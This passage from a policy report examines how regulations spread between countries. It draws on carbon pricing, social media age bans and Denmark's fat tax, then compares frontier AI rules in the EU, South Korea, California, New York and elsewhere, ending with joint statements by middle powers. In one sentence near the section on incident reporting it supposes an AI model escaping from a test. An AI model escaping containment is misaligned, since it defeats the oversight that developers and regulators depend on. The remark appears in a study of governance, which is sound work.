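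Companies mostly lobbied for exemptions instead of going to court. In 1993 Sweden cut its carbon tax for manufacturers to a quarter of the normal rate, which helped the tax survive but also weakened it.

Carbon pricing spread slowly until 2005, when the EU started a market in emission permits that covered 25 countries. By May 2026 there were 87 carbon pricing policies worldwide, covering just over 29 percent of greenhouse gas emissions, according to the World Bank (2026). Reuters (2026) reported that the newest were in India, Japan, Mauritania, Serbia and Vietnam. But Australia repealed its carbon price in 2014 after two years, and Canada abolished its federal charge on fuel in April 2025, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*.

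Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff's *Global benefits of the international diffusion of carbon pricing policies* (2023) estimates how much one country's carbon price reduces emissions in others. It finds that for many countries the cuts abroad could be larger than those at home. Their earlier working paper, *The International Diffusion of Policies for Climate Change Mitigation* (2022), explains the method in detail and gives more of the numbers.

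The working paper applies event history analysis to 179 countries from 1988 onwards, giving more weight to earlier adopters that are nearby and have large economies. If Canada adopts a carbon price when no other country has one, the chance that the United States adopts one in any given year rises by 16 percent. This is a small absolute increase if the yearly chance is low. For example, a yearly chance of 1 percent would become 1.16 percent, and the chance over ten years would rise from 9.6 to 11 percent.

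The researchers then simulated, for each country in turn, a world in which that country alone adopted a carbon price in 1988 and the policy spread by chance. For 89 percent of countries, the expected emissions cuts abroad by 2019 were larger than the cuts at home. When the simulation started from the actual policies of 2020, the figure for the remaining countries was 76 percent. Belgium and the Czech Republic had the largest effects abroad in the first simulation because they are close to several big emitters. Most members of the G20, which includes Canada, had larger effects at home.

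There are reasons to be careful with these results:

- The simulation assumes that every copy is as strict as the original. The researchers did find that later adopters had not generally started with lower prices.
- The data treat the EU's single decision in 2003 as a separate adoption by each member state. This could make neighbours seem to copy each other more than they did, although the result held when the researchers allowed for differences between continents.
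- When the researchers looked at taxes and permit markets separately, they found no statistically significant diffusion of either.
- As a check, they replaced the real distances between countries with random ones, and the effect lost its significance. But that estimate was so imprecise that it could not rule out an effect as large as the original one.

Linsenmeier and colleagues say the emission figures indicate only an order of magnitude. They also found that diffusion would raise the share of countries with a carbon price by only about 11 percentage points by 2050.

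Carbon pricing is the closest match for AI safety in how little a small country gains by acting alone. Emissions warm the whole planet, so a small country benefits little from its own cuts unless others join in. Similarly, Canada gains little from a safer model in Canada if attackers abroad can use a more dangerous one. But a carbon tax is much easier to enforce, because Finland can tax a power station on its own territory, while a developer can train its model in Texas, outside Canada's reach.

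### Australia's minimum age for social media

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required large platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. The maximum fine is A$49.5 million, according to Segye Ilbo's *호주서 시작된 청소년 SNS 규제… 세계 각국으로 확산*. Reddit challenged the law in the High Court two days after it took effect.

*Early Lessons from Australia's Teen Social Media Ban* (Jahangir and Scott, 2026) reports that platforms had removed or restricted more than 4.7 million accounts by mid-January. But when the regulator, eSafety, surveyed parents whose children had held accounts before the ban, nearly 70 percent said their children still had one on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok.

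Later research was no more encouraging. An evaluation for eSafety followed more than 4,000 children and their families. After three months, the share of children using at least one restricted platform had fallen only from nearly 86 to just over 81 percent, according to tportal's *Australski eksperiment podbacio*. The share with their own accounts fell further, from 52 to 42 percent, but about half of those who had kept an account said the platform had never checked their age. A separate university study of 408 adolescents found that more than 85 percent of under-16s were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026).

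Other governments followed anyway. Indonesia restricted accounts for under-16s in March 2026, and Brazil began requiring platforms to link children's accounts to their parents' accounts. Türkiye's parliament passed a ban for under-15s in April, and it came into force on 1 November (Legal 500, *Türkiye’s New Age Verification Regime For Social Media Is Now In Force*, 2026). Britain announced a ban for under-16s in June (ABC News, *The UK is banning children's social media use*, 2026) and plans to start it in 2027. Greece has passed a ban for under-15s (VietnamPlus, *Nhiều nước đặt giới hạn tuổi sử dụng mạng xã hội*), and Andorra set a minimum age of 16 on 26 November (Biometric Update, *Andorra sets 16 years as minimum age*).

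News reports often count more than 20 followers by including proposals as well as laws. *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* (Perrino, 2026) found in October that more than 60 countries were formally exploring restrictions and only seven had put bans into effect. Malaysia postponed its ban from June 2026 to January 2027 after companies declined to comply with its identity checks, although some other lists count it as in force. In August, France's Constitutional Council struck down a ban for under-15s because its restriction of free expression was neither necessary nor proportionate. Estonia, Mexico and South Africa have ruled out or opposed a full ban.

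Politicians have cited Australia. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, mentioned the debates in Australia, Europe and Canada when he told officials on 3 November to look into restrictions quickly. But governments also drew on Jonathan Haidt's best-selling book *The Anxious Generation*, which in 2024 proposed a minimum age of 16 for social media, and many parents were already worried. Some of these countries might well have acted without Australia.

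A larger government may also replace copies of a smaller state's law with a milder law. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would ban social media for under-13s and let children from 13 up to 15 have limited accounts under their parents' control (NTV's *Avrupa, sosyal medyada çocuklara kalkan oluşturuyor. İşte ülke ülke alınan önlemler* (2026)). Perrino says it would override national proposals across the EU. European countries that had planned to follow Australia would then have a lower age limit than they wanted.

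Of these cases, Australia's law on teenagers' use of social media is the most similar to frontier AI regulation, because the companies are mostly American, design their software abroad and can alter it for one country. Google and Meta belong to both industries. The main difference is that a frontier safety law could work badly for years before the government found out. Australia learned within four months that its law was working badly, because anyone can measure whether teenagers still use TikTok.

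### Denmark's tax on saturated fat

In October 2011 Denmark became the first country to tax saturated fat, charging 16 kroner (about two euros) per kilogram of it in butter, meat, oil and other foods. Danes complained about prices and drove to Germany for cheaper butter, food companies objected to the paperwork, and business groups argued that the tax broke EU law. In November 2012 the government announced that it would abolish the tax, and it did so at the start of 2013, before any court had ruled on the tax's legality. It also dropped a planned tax on sugar.

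Denmark's tax on saturated fat probably worked to some extent. Researchers estimated in 2016, three years after Denmark ended the tax, that it had reduced Danes' intake of saturated fat by about 4 percent. Colombia has taxed some processed foods since 2023, partly because of their saturated fat, but no country appears to have copied the Danish tax.

Danes could easily avoid their country's fat tax by shopping in Germany, and it is even easier for a Canadian to download an open-weight model that nobody may sell in Canada. The comparison is weaker on cost, because shoppers across Denmark paid the fat tax, whereas a duty to test frontier models would fall on a few rich companies and most voters would never notice it.

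### Why some rules spread and others did not

| Rule | Early results | Ease of copying | Courts | International backing | Cost to the adopter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain packs | Modest fall in smoking | Very easy | Upheld | Strong | Mostly legal fees |
| Financial sandbox | Good for firms, by the regulator's account | Very easy | No challenge | Came later | Very low |
| Carbon pricing | Unclear for years | Harder | Mostly upheld | Strong | High for industry and drivers |
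| Minimum age of 16 | Poor | Easy to write, hard to enforce | French version struck down | Little at first | Low for governments |
| Saturated fat tax | Unknown until after repeal | Fairly easy | No ruling | Little | Higher food prices |

Five cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, but they make some explanations less likely. A rule doesn't need good results to spread, since age limits have spread much faster than plain packs despite far worse results. A high cost doesn't always stop a rule from spreading either. Carbon pricing costs voters more than the Danish fat tax did and still spread, though it took 36 years to cover less than a third of the world's emissions.

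International backing may explain part of that difference. The World Bank helped governments prepare carbon pricing, and the Kyoto and Paris agreements gave them a reason to do so. Plain packs also had international support. In 2008, four years before Australia's law took effect, guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty recommended that governments consider them. Some later adopters may therefore have been following the guidelines rather than Australia. Frontier AI has no treaty with such specific guidelines.

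The court cases mattered because foreign governments could see that they would face the same opponents. Australia spent millions of dollars defending its law, and every later adopter benefited from the result. A Canadian AI law that survived a challenge under the North American trade agreement would help Mexico directly but would do less for Japan or Brazil, which have different treaties and constitutions.

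### Whether governments waited for results

Most of the early followers acted before the first country's results were known. Norway and Sweden taxed carbon a year after Finland, and four governments in Asia and the Pacific opened regulatory sandboxes before Britain had reported on its own. When Ireland, Britain and France approved plain cigarette packs in 2015, they had early surveys of smokers' reactions but not the Australian government's estimate of the effect on smoking. Linsenmeier and colleagues think imitation was more important than learning in the spread of carbon pricing, because neighbouring countries adopted it too soon after each other to learn much.

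Age limits are a harder test because some governments acted after the bad news from Australia. Britain announced its ban about ten weeks after eSafety's first report. Its government may have concluded that the problem was enforcement rather than the idea itself. Türkiye's age checks are much stricter than Australia's. Platforms must accept a digital token from the government's online service, and the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye’s age limits alone cannot protect children online, experts warn*. Türkiye may have learned from Australia's mistakes, but its rules could also reflect the state's long-standing wish to control social media.

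A government that wants its law to spread therefore can't count on good implementation to persuade the first few countries to adopt it. Those countries are more likely to copy the text of the law, because that is what is available at the time. Several countries could copy a badly drafted definition or omit the same enforcement power before anyone notices the problem.

Implementation matters more later. Perrino thinks technical limits have helped turn some governments away from full bans and towards rules about safer design, including in Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act. Results can also help a law survive at home. When Danish ministers decided to scrap their tax, they had no good estimate of what it had achieved.

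### When the product is designed abroad

A country can protect its own people from cigarettes and social media by regulating what companies sell or offer there. Australia's plain packaging rule, for example, works in Australia even if Indonesia still allows colourful packs. A local rule on frontier AI gives weaker protection because an attacker may be abroad, where the rule does not apply.

A government has to change a product's design to remove the danger at its source, and American authorities have had more success doing this with social media than Australia, which mostly got accounts closed. In 2026 Meta reached a settlement with 48 US states under which it will pay up to $17 billion over ten years and change its products, according to Infobae's *Más de 20 países prohibieron las redes sociales a menores* (2026). Under-18s will have daily time limits that only parents can switch off, and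 the apps will block under-18s at night by default. The states' advantage came only partly from Meta being an American company. They also had a much bigger market than Australia and could sue for damages.

The EU tried to regulate conduct abroad when it extended carbon pricing to aviation in January 2012. Airlines flying to or from Europe had to hold carbon permits for the whole flight, including the part over the Atlantic or the United States. American airlines sued and lost in the EU's highest court. China told its airlines not to comply, and Congress passed a law that let the transport secretary forbid American airlines to comply. In November 2012, the Commission said it would suspend the rule for flights to and from other continents. Flights within Europe still need permits.

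## How far AI regulation has been copied

Other middle powers have so far adopted very few of the rules that bind frontier AI developers in Europe. It is still early to judge how far AI rules will spread, since the EU adopted its AI Act only in 2024 and plain cigarette packaging took years to spread. But governments have already published many documents about AI, and researchers can compare what obligations, if any, those documents impose.

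### Twenty jurisdictions compared

The most detailed comparison is the August 2026 working paper by Schwab and colleagues. It covers the EU, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The researchers chose them partly for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read. The sample isn't random, so the paper's percentages may not hold for middle powers in general.

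The team looked for laws, guidance, strategies and bills that deal with general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. It found 101 documents and divided them into 382 provisions, usually one for each section of a document. For each provision, it recorded who must do what and whether the document is binding law. It also recorded when a full search of a jurisdiction found nothing in an area, so readers can tell which jurisdictions have no rule and which were not checked.

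AI provisions cover similar subjects in almost every jurisdiction. Sixteen of the twenty, for example, have provisions on risk assessment, and sixteen have provisions on testing. But the provisions vary greatly in legal force. Only 85 of the 382, or 22 percent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, which together make up more than half. The United Kingdom has 12 and South Korea has 8.

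Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own, though two of them, France and Germany, are subject to EU law. The ten also seem to include the United Arab Emirates, whose only binding provisions come from a financial free zone in Dubai. The other seven are Chile, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Switzerland.

Many of the binding provisions have nothing to do with frontier developers. All twelve British provisions are in two laws, one on online safety and one on crime, and none puts a duty on providers of general-purpose models. Brazil's come from criminal law and rules for courts and elections. One Brazilian resolution requires harmful incidents involving generative AI to be reported within 72 hours, but it applies only within the court system. Schwab and colleagues count this resolution as binding law in their analysis but list it as soft law in their references,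 so their total for Brazil may be too high.

Duties to report serious incidents are especially rare. The team found nine provisions on this that apply to AI providers, and only three are binding and in force. All three are EU law, so no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU legally requires providers to report serious AI incidents. California does, but the study leaves out the United States.

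These counts measure how much governments have written rather than how strict their rules are, because a law with many short sections produces more provisions than a law with a few long ones. The study also leaves out defence and national security, where governments often don't publish their rules. Its categories come partly from the AI Act, which helps explain why the EU's rules appear so complete. Language models helped extract about four-fifths of the records, though a researcher checked each one.

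A bigger limitation is that the team read the rules but mostly could not observe what happens in practice. A Japanese expert told them that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". A bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence. Some governments therefore have more influence over companies than their lack of binding law suggests, though both examples involve companies that the government already supervises or buys from.

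### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea has come closest to the EU in regulating developers. Its AI Basic Act, which CSET translates as the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, passed in December 2024. The act and the decree that fills in its details took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The agency, part of the US government, advises American companies to check whether they comply before launching a product in Korea.

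The act applies to foreign AI systems that affect Korean users, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). A foreign company must appoint a representative in Korea if its worldwide revenue reaches 1 trillion won (about $680 million), its Korean revenue reaches 10 billion won, or it averages more than a million daily users in the country (Cho, 2026, *Could you be fined for AI content?*). Officials expect this to cover only a handful of companies, such as Google and OpenAI. A local representative would make it harder for a developer to claim, as DeepSeek did in Italy, that it doesn't operate in the country.

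Korea's AI act requires companies to disclose that content is AI-generated. It also sets extra duties for "high-impact" AI, which makes important decisions in areas such as energy, transport and finance, and safety duties for "high-performance" AI, the Korean term for the most advanced systems. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported just before the act took effect that the government knew of no Korean service that counted as high-impact and no model anywhere that counted as high-performance. If the government was right, only the disclosure rules applied to anyone on the first day.

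Korea's penalties are small. A company risks a fine only if it ignores an order to correct a problem, and the maximum is 30 million won (about $20,300). The EU can fine even a small developer of general-purpose models up to €15 million, more than 800 times as much. The Korean government also promised not to investigate or punish anyone for at least a year. In the firm's-choice model, the expected penalty for defying the law is close to zero for a company the size of OpenAI.

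Companies have complained anyway. *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026) cites a survey in which 98 percent of 101 Korean AI startups had no system for complying. In November 2026 a Korean lawyer said it was still unclear which company has which duties, and that victims have too little recourse when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Parliament's first follow-up amendments, which took effect in July, concerned other matters. They direct public bodies to consider AI products first when buying and provide support for people who have trouble using AI (Edaily, 2026, *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*).

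### Does South Korea require developers to test their models?

Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. But in the section on testing they list two binding provisions that apply to the company that built the model, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of the Korean act, and they don't explain the difference.

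The abstract is probably right. The Korea Legislation Research Institute translates the title of Article 30 as "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", which suggests that the article helps companies that choose to have their systems checked. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* also describes the act as supporting self-verification and certification. None of the paper's main researchers was proficient in Korean, so they relied on machine translation checked by experts and could easily have made an error about one article.

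Article 32 sets out the safety duties for advanced systems. Cooley says that operators may have to manage risks throughout a system's life, protect users and report these measures to the science ministry. This is a binding duty to assess risk, and of the twenty jurisdictions, only the EU and South Korea impose one on developers across the whole economy. But developers can assess risk in writing alone, whereas the EU also requires them to test the model.

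### A model that only one law covers

The two laws also differ on which models are dangerous enough to regulate. For example, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 21 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10^25 operations by the usual formula.

| | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| This model | Five times the threshold | Half the threshold |
| Other conditions | None needed for the presumption | Must be state of the art and pose a severe risk |
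| Result | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Outside the high-performance class |

In Europe, the developer has heavier duties unless it can rebut the presumption. In South Korea, the model fails the first of three conditions, and Schwab and colleagues report that it must meet all three, so its capabilities don't matter. A company could cite the Korean threshold to argue that the European one is too low, or Europe could cite its own to argue that the Korean one is too high.

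If the developer trained a successor with 3 × 10^26 operations, it would pass the Korean threshold but would be regulated only if it also met the other two conditions. These conditions probably explain why the government thought no existing model qualified, because outside estimates had already put xAI's Grok 4 above 10^26. Because a regulated model must be state of the art, a model could also leave the regulated class as newer ones overtake it, even if millions of people still use it.

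### Did other countries copy the AI Act?

South Korea could plausibly have copied the EU, since its parliament passed its AI act a few months after the EU adopted one. The Korean act's high-impact category also resembles the EU's high-risk category. For example, both include systems that assess schoolchildren, according to CSET's translation of the Korean act.

The EU's AI Act probably influenced the structure of Korea's AI law, but the rules closest to frontier safety have at least one other likely source. The compute threshold of 10^26 suggests American influence, because President Biden used the same number in an executive order in October 2023 and California later put it into law. The threshold also suits Korea's own developers, none of which had reached it. Korean lawmakers had introduced AI bills before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the final Korean law merged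 nineteen bills. Mok thinks the 2024 AI safety summit in Seoul gave politicians another reason to act quickly.

Brazil's main AI bill, introduced in May 2023, draws on the European approach. Like the AI Act, it bans some uses of AI and puts stricter rules on high-risk ones, and the legal experts who drafted its first version had studied the European proposal. It would also require AI providers to report serious incidents, but Schwab and colleagues note that it leaves a regulator to set the deadline later. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, but in July 2026 it was still in committee in the lower house.

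Chile provides clearer evidence of copying, and shows that copying can achieve little. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that the government's revised text closely followed the AI Act. Universities, companies and civil society groups opposed the text at public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

Vietnam and Kazakhstan have both passed AI laws. Kazakhstan's, signed in November 2025 and in force since January 2026, bans AI that manipulates people, exploits their vulnerabilities or scores their social behaviour. The EU's AI Act also bans these three practices, and the combination is specific enough that some EU influence is likely. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, sorts AI systems by risk and provides for high-risk ones to undergo a conformity assessment, a term used in European product law. This is weaker evidence of EU influence,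 because Vietnam already used such assessments for other products.

Both countries also require labels on some AI-generated content. The EU's AI Act does too, but China introduced such a requirement in January 2023, before the EU had adopted the Act. Both countries neighbour China and trade heavily with it, so they may have taken the idea from there. Attributing every labelling rule to the EU would overstate its influence.

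Some governments have reasons not to copy the AI Act. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports objections that European rules may not suit countries with different social norms, economies and capacity for enforcement. An expert who reviewed the Swiss findings for Schwab and colleagues said Switzerland lacks domestic AI rules because it relies on the AI Act's reach beyond the EU. A Swiss law may seem unnecessary if Swiss companies already follow EU law to sell in the EU and developers use the same safeguards in Switzerland as in the EU.

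### Safety institutes

AI safety institutes spread much faster than laws. Britain and the United States announced the first two around the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Japan set one up in February 2024. That May, ten countries and the EU signed a statement in Seoul promising an international network of them. South Korea and Canada launched institutes in November 2024, and India announced one in January 2025.

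There is good evidence that governments learned from each other here. They used the same name, met regularly and agreed to share their work. However, several of them made these plans together at summits, so they were not simply copying Britain. They had also all seen AI progress rapidly since ChatGPT.

Before Canada opened its AI safety institute, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?* compared two bodies it could copy. The British institute tested AI models and stayed out of regulation, while the EU's AI Office could also make companies comply with rules. The paper suggested that Canada might combine the two approaches and even block unsafe releases, though this would need a new law. Canada opened its institute without the power to enforce rules or block releases.

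Schwab and colleagues identified 31 bodies that governments had created, or planned to create, specifically for AI. Only four have, or would have, enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and an office proposed in a Kenyan bill. A minister can often create an advisory institute by announcing it and giving it a budget, while a regulator that can give companies orders usually needs an act of parliament.

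In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Other countries had treated the American institute as a partner, but its new tasks included protecting American technology from burdensome foreign regulation, which meant resisting some of those countries' laws.

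The international network later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Canada used the same phrase, "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", in its institute's name. The phrase is unusual enough to be direct evidence of copying, but copying a name is the kind of copying that matters least for safety. The British institute, for example, kept testing frontier models after its name changed.

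### From California to New York

The clearest copying of frontier AI rules has been between US states. California and New York have both passed laws on frontier developers, and their bills share much of their wording. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law and that states remain an important source of binding rules.

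California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which included several of the same ideas. Newsom signed a milder California law, SB 53, that September. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it to be more like SB 53. The legislature did so in 2026.

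| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as first passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Term for the danger | Critical harm | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Main companies covered | Over $100 million in training costs | Over $100 million in training costs | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
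| Normal deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |

All four texts use the threshold of 10^26 operations, but they could all have taken it from Biden's executive order, so the terms and the revenue figure are better evidence of copying. New York first followed a Californian bill that never became law, then changed its text to match one that did. Hochul said that New York's law built on California's.

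President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the threshold remains in state laws and in South Korea's decree. A government can therefore influence others with a rule it later abandons, or even a bill it never passes.

Copying California's law had mixed results for safety. New York dropped its proposed ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, which was the part of the bill most likely to change a developer's conduct. It also cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. But it kept its shorter deadline for incident reports and created an office to oversee developers, so its law is stricter than California's in those respects. The weaker law was also more useful than a stronger bill that Governor Hochul might have vetoed.

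Illinois has taken up the same subject in SB 315. Democrats control all three state governments, so even a close match in Illinois would not show that a Republican-controlled state would adopt the idea. DellaVigna and Kim found that party control had become the best predictor of copying between states. Foreign governments might adopt the same text because developers already comply with it, but those that want more information than California gets would have to add requirements.

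### The spread of restraint

Governments can also copy each other's decisions to delay, soften or abandon rules. Several governments made such decisions from January 2025 onward. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, and Canada's AI bill had lapsed two weeks earlier. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The same week, the European Commission said it would withdraw its proposal on AI liability. The governor of Virginia vetoed a bill on high-risk AI in March, and Colorado postponed its law on high-risk AI in August. The British government had said in 2024 that it would legislate on the most powerful models, but had not done so two years later.

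The EU's Digital Omnibus of 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Schwab and colleagues, it also removed the Commission's power to make a code of practice generally valid across the EU. That power matters for frontier AI because, without it, the code for general-purpose models remains voluntary.

These decisions may have had a shared cause, because the American election gave many governments the same reason to worry about regulating American companies. But the EU might have postponed some of its rules whoever had won. Mario Draghi's report on the EU's competitiveness had already warned in September 2024 about the burden of the EU's technology rules, and the technical standards that companies needed to comply with the AI Act were late.

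South Korea offers more direct evidence. According to The Korea Herald, officials said they might extend the grace period before enforcing the country's AI law, depending on how international standards and market conditions developed. Mok reports that the co-head of Korea's Startup Alliance asked why the country had to be first, and notes that most of the EU's AI Act was not yet in force. Each time the EU delays its rules, Korean companies have a stronger argument for delaying Korea's.

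South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026. Such cases are hard to classify because governments drop drafts for many reasons, including poor drafting and changes of minister. Decisions not to regulate are also harder to count than laws, because a minister who reads about the Digital Omnibus and decides not to propose a bill leaves no record.

While other governments retreated, South Korea, Kazakhstan and Vietnam brought AI laws into force between January and March 2026, and California's law on frontier developers took effect that January. These governments mostly chose lighter duties. Governments have been more willing to say they regulate AI than to impose rules that large developers would resist.

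### What travels and what stays behind

Legal terms for AI spread easily, but "general-purpose AI", the EU's most important term for frontier safety, has not been widely adopted. Schwab and colleagues found 52 legal or official definitions, of which 27 use the term "generative AI" and only eight use "general-purpose AI". Governments outside the EU have also adopted its category of high-risk systems much more readily than its category of general-purpose models. The high-risk category covers uses of AI, and regulators already supervise many of the organisations involved.

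Advisory institutions, such as the AI safety institutes, have spread, and so have transparency duties. The EU, South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan all require companies to disclose some AI-generated content, and California and New York require frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. Labels cost companies little, and officials can check whether they are there. Neither labelling content nor publishing a framework makes a developer train a safer model, but outsiders can hold a developer to what its framework promises.

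Binding duties on developers have hardly spread between countries. Of the 136 provisions on testing in the twenty jurisdictions, only six are in binding law, and two of those just set up administrative structures or rely on the state to do the testing. Governments have copied the idea that AI should be tested but have not agreed on a passing standard, and most of the 136 provisions do not specify what result a model must achieve.

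Companies' documents show a similar contrast between European privacy law and the AI Act. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI providers still use the GDPR's terms in their privacy policies worldwide. It found little sign of the AI Act, which only one provider, France's Mistral, mentioned explicitly. Privacy policies are an unlikely place to find safety rules, and the study came out before the Commission could enforce the duties for general-purpose models. Still, the findings suggest that the AI Act had not yet become a standard reference for companies the way the GDPR had.

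Unlike a copied definition, a binding duty requires experts who can check a developer's work and risks a dispute with Washington. South Korea's experience suggests that even a government willing to legislate may set the threshold so high, and the fine so low, that developers can ignore the law.

Countries may be more likely to copy a binding duty if they can add it to a system they already have. India's computer emergency response team requires organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours, and its guidelines now list AI-assisted exploitation among the events that must be reported. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells financial firms to report suspicious activity that involves generative AI. Schwab and colleagues found that AI reporting requirements added to existing systems are usually based on guidance, and they apply to companies that use AI rather than those that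 build it. They would also miss a model that escaped from a test without causing a data breach or a suspicious payment. But many countries have similar reporting systems, so if one government wrote a good rule for when AI incidents must be reported, others could adopt it without creating a new regulator.

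## Middle powers acting together

Governments usually copy a law one at a time, often years apart, so a developer can deal with each separately. If several middle powers adopted the same rule on the same day, a developer that refused would lose all of their markets at once, and the United States would have to decide whether to punish all of those countries. So far middle powers have agreed on statements about frontier AI, but the only joint law is the EU's.

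### What a larger market changes

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer earns 15 percent of its worldwide profit in the EU, 5 percent each in Japan and Britain, 3 percent in South Korea, and 2 percent each in Canada and Australia. Suppose also that the developer cannot limit its compliance with a rule to one market, and that ignoring the rule would cost more than leaving the markets where it applies. The developer then obeys only if obeying costs less than the profit it would lose by leaving.

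| Who makes the demand | Profit lost by leaving | If obeying costs 3% | If obeying costs 10% | If obeying costs 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2% | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Canada, Australia and South Korea | 7% | Obeys | Leaves | Leaves |
| The EU | 15% | Obeys | Obeys | Leaves |
| All except the EU | 17% | Obeys | Obeys | Leaves |
| All except Canada | 30% | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys |
| All six | 32% | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys |

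Canada gains a lot from joining a group because it cannot enforce even the cheapest of these demands alone. The EU needs partners only for the most expensive one. The developer's decision would not change if Canada left the group, but if the EU left, the remaining five members would have 17 percent and the developer would leave their markets.

A bigger group doesn't help with duties that a developer can meet locally, such as a delay before release. The members' shares also add up only if every member demands the same thing, and the EU and South Korea already use different compute thresholds.

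### Why a member might leave

Suppose the six have a rule that costs the developer 20 percent of its profit and makes its models safer everywhere. The added safety is worth $200 million a year to Canada. The United States then offers Canada tariff cuts worth $1 billion a year if it drops the rule. The developer will keep following the rule because the other five still have it, so Canada can take the $1 billion and still get the $200 million. Canada would gain from accepting even a much smaller offer.

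The EU would have to weigh leaving more carefully, because the rule would end without it. Washington would have to offer the EU more than the rule was worth to it. But Washington could also make offers to the smaller members one at a time. If Japan and Britain accepted, the group's share would fall to 22 percent and the rule would survive. If South Korea also accepted, the share would fall to 19 percent and the developer would stop complying.

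Access to models could be as tempting as lower tariffs. The US government could let organisations in a cooperative country use a restricted model early, as it did with Mythos for selected American organisations.

One remedy is a rule that takes effect only once countries with a large enough combined market have joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a similar clause. At least 55 countries had to ratify the treaty, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55 percent of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which let Russia ask for something in return. Russia ratified it in 2004, a few months after the EU agreed to support its entry to the World Trade Organization.

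### The September 2026 statement

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint statement on frontier AI. News reports give different numbers of signatory countries, probably because two Finnish leaders signed. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission.

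The leaders called on companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement doesn't define these thresholds. The word "mandatory" appears only in the request to companies, and no signatory promised to pass a law.

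Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also prefers that model but left the institution's form open because some governments have reservations about the UN. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or pause, and that Stubb hopes the United States and China will eventually join. Karadeglija's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that President Trump told the UN the day after the launch that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

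Japan, Britain and South Korea were not on the original list. In the example above, they account for 13 of the 17 percentage points from outside the EU. France, Italy and Poland did not sign either, although the Commission's president did.

### The Paris call

On 9 November President Macron of France hosted a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, which ended with the Paris call for AI safety and security. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada names these signatories:

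- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
- **Civil society:** LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri.

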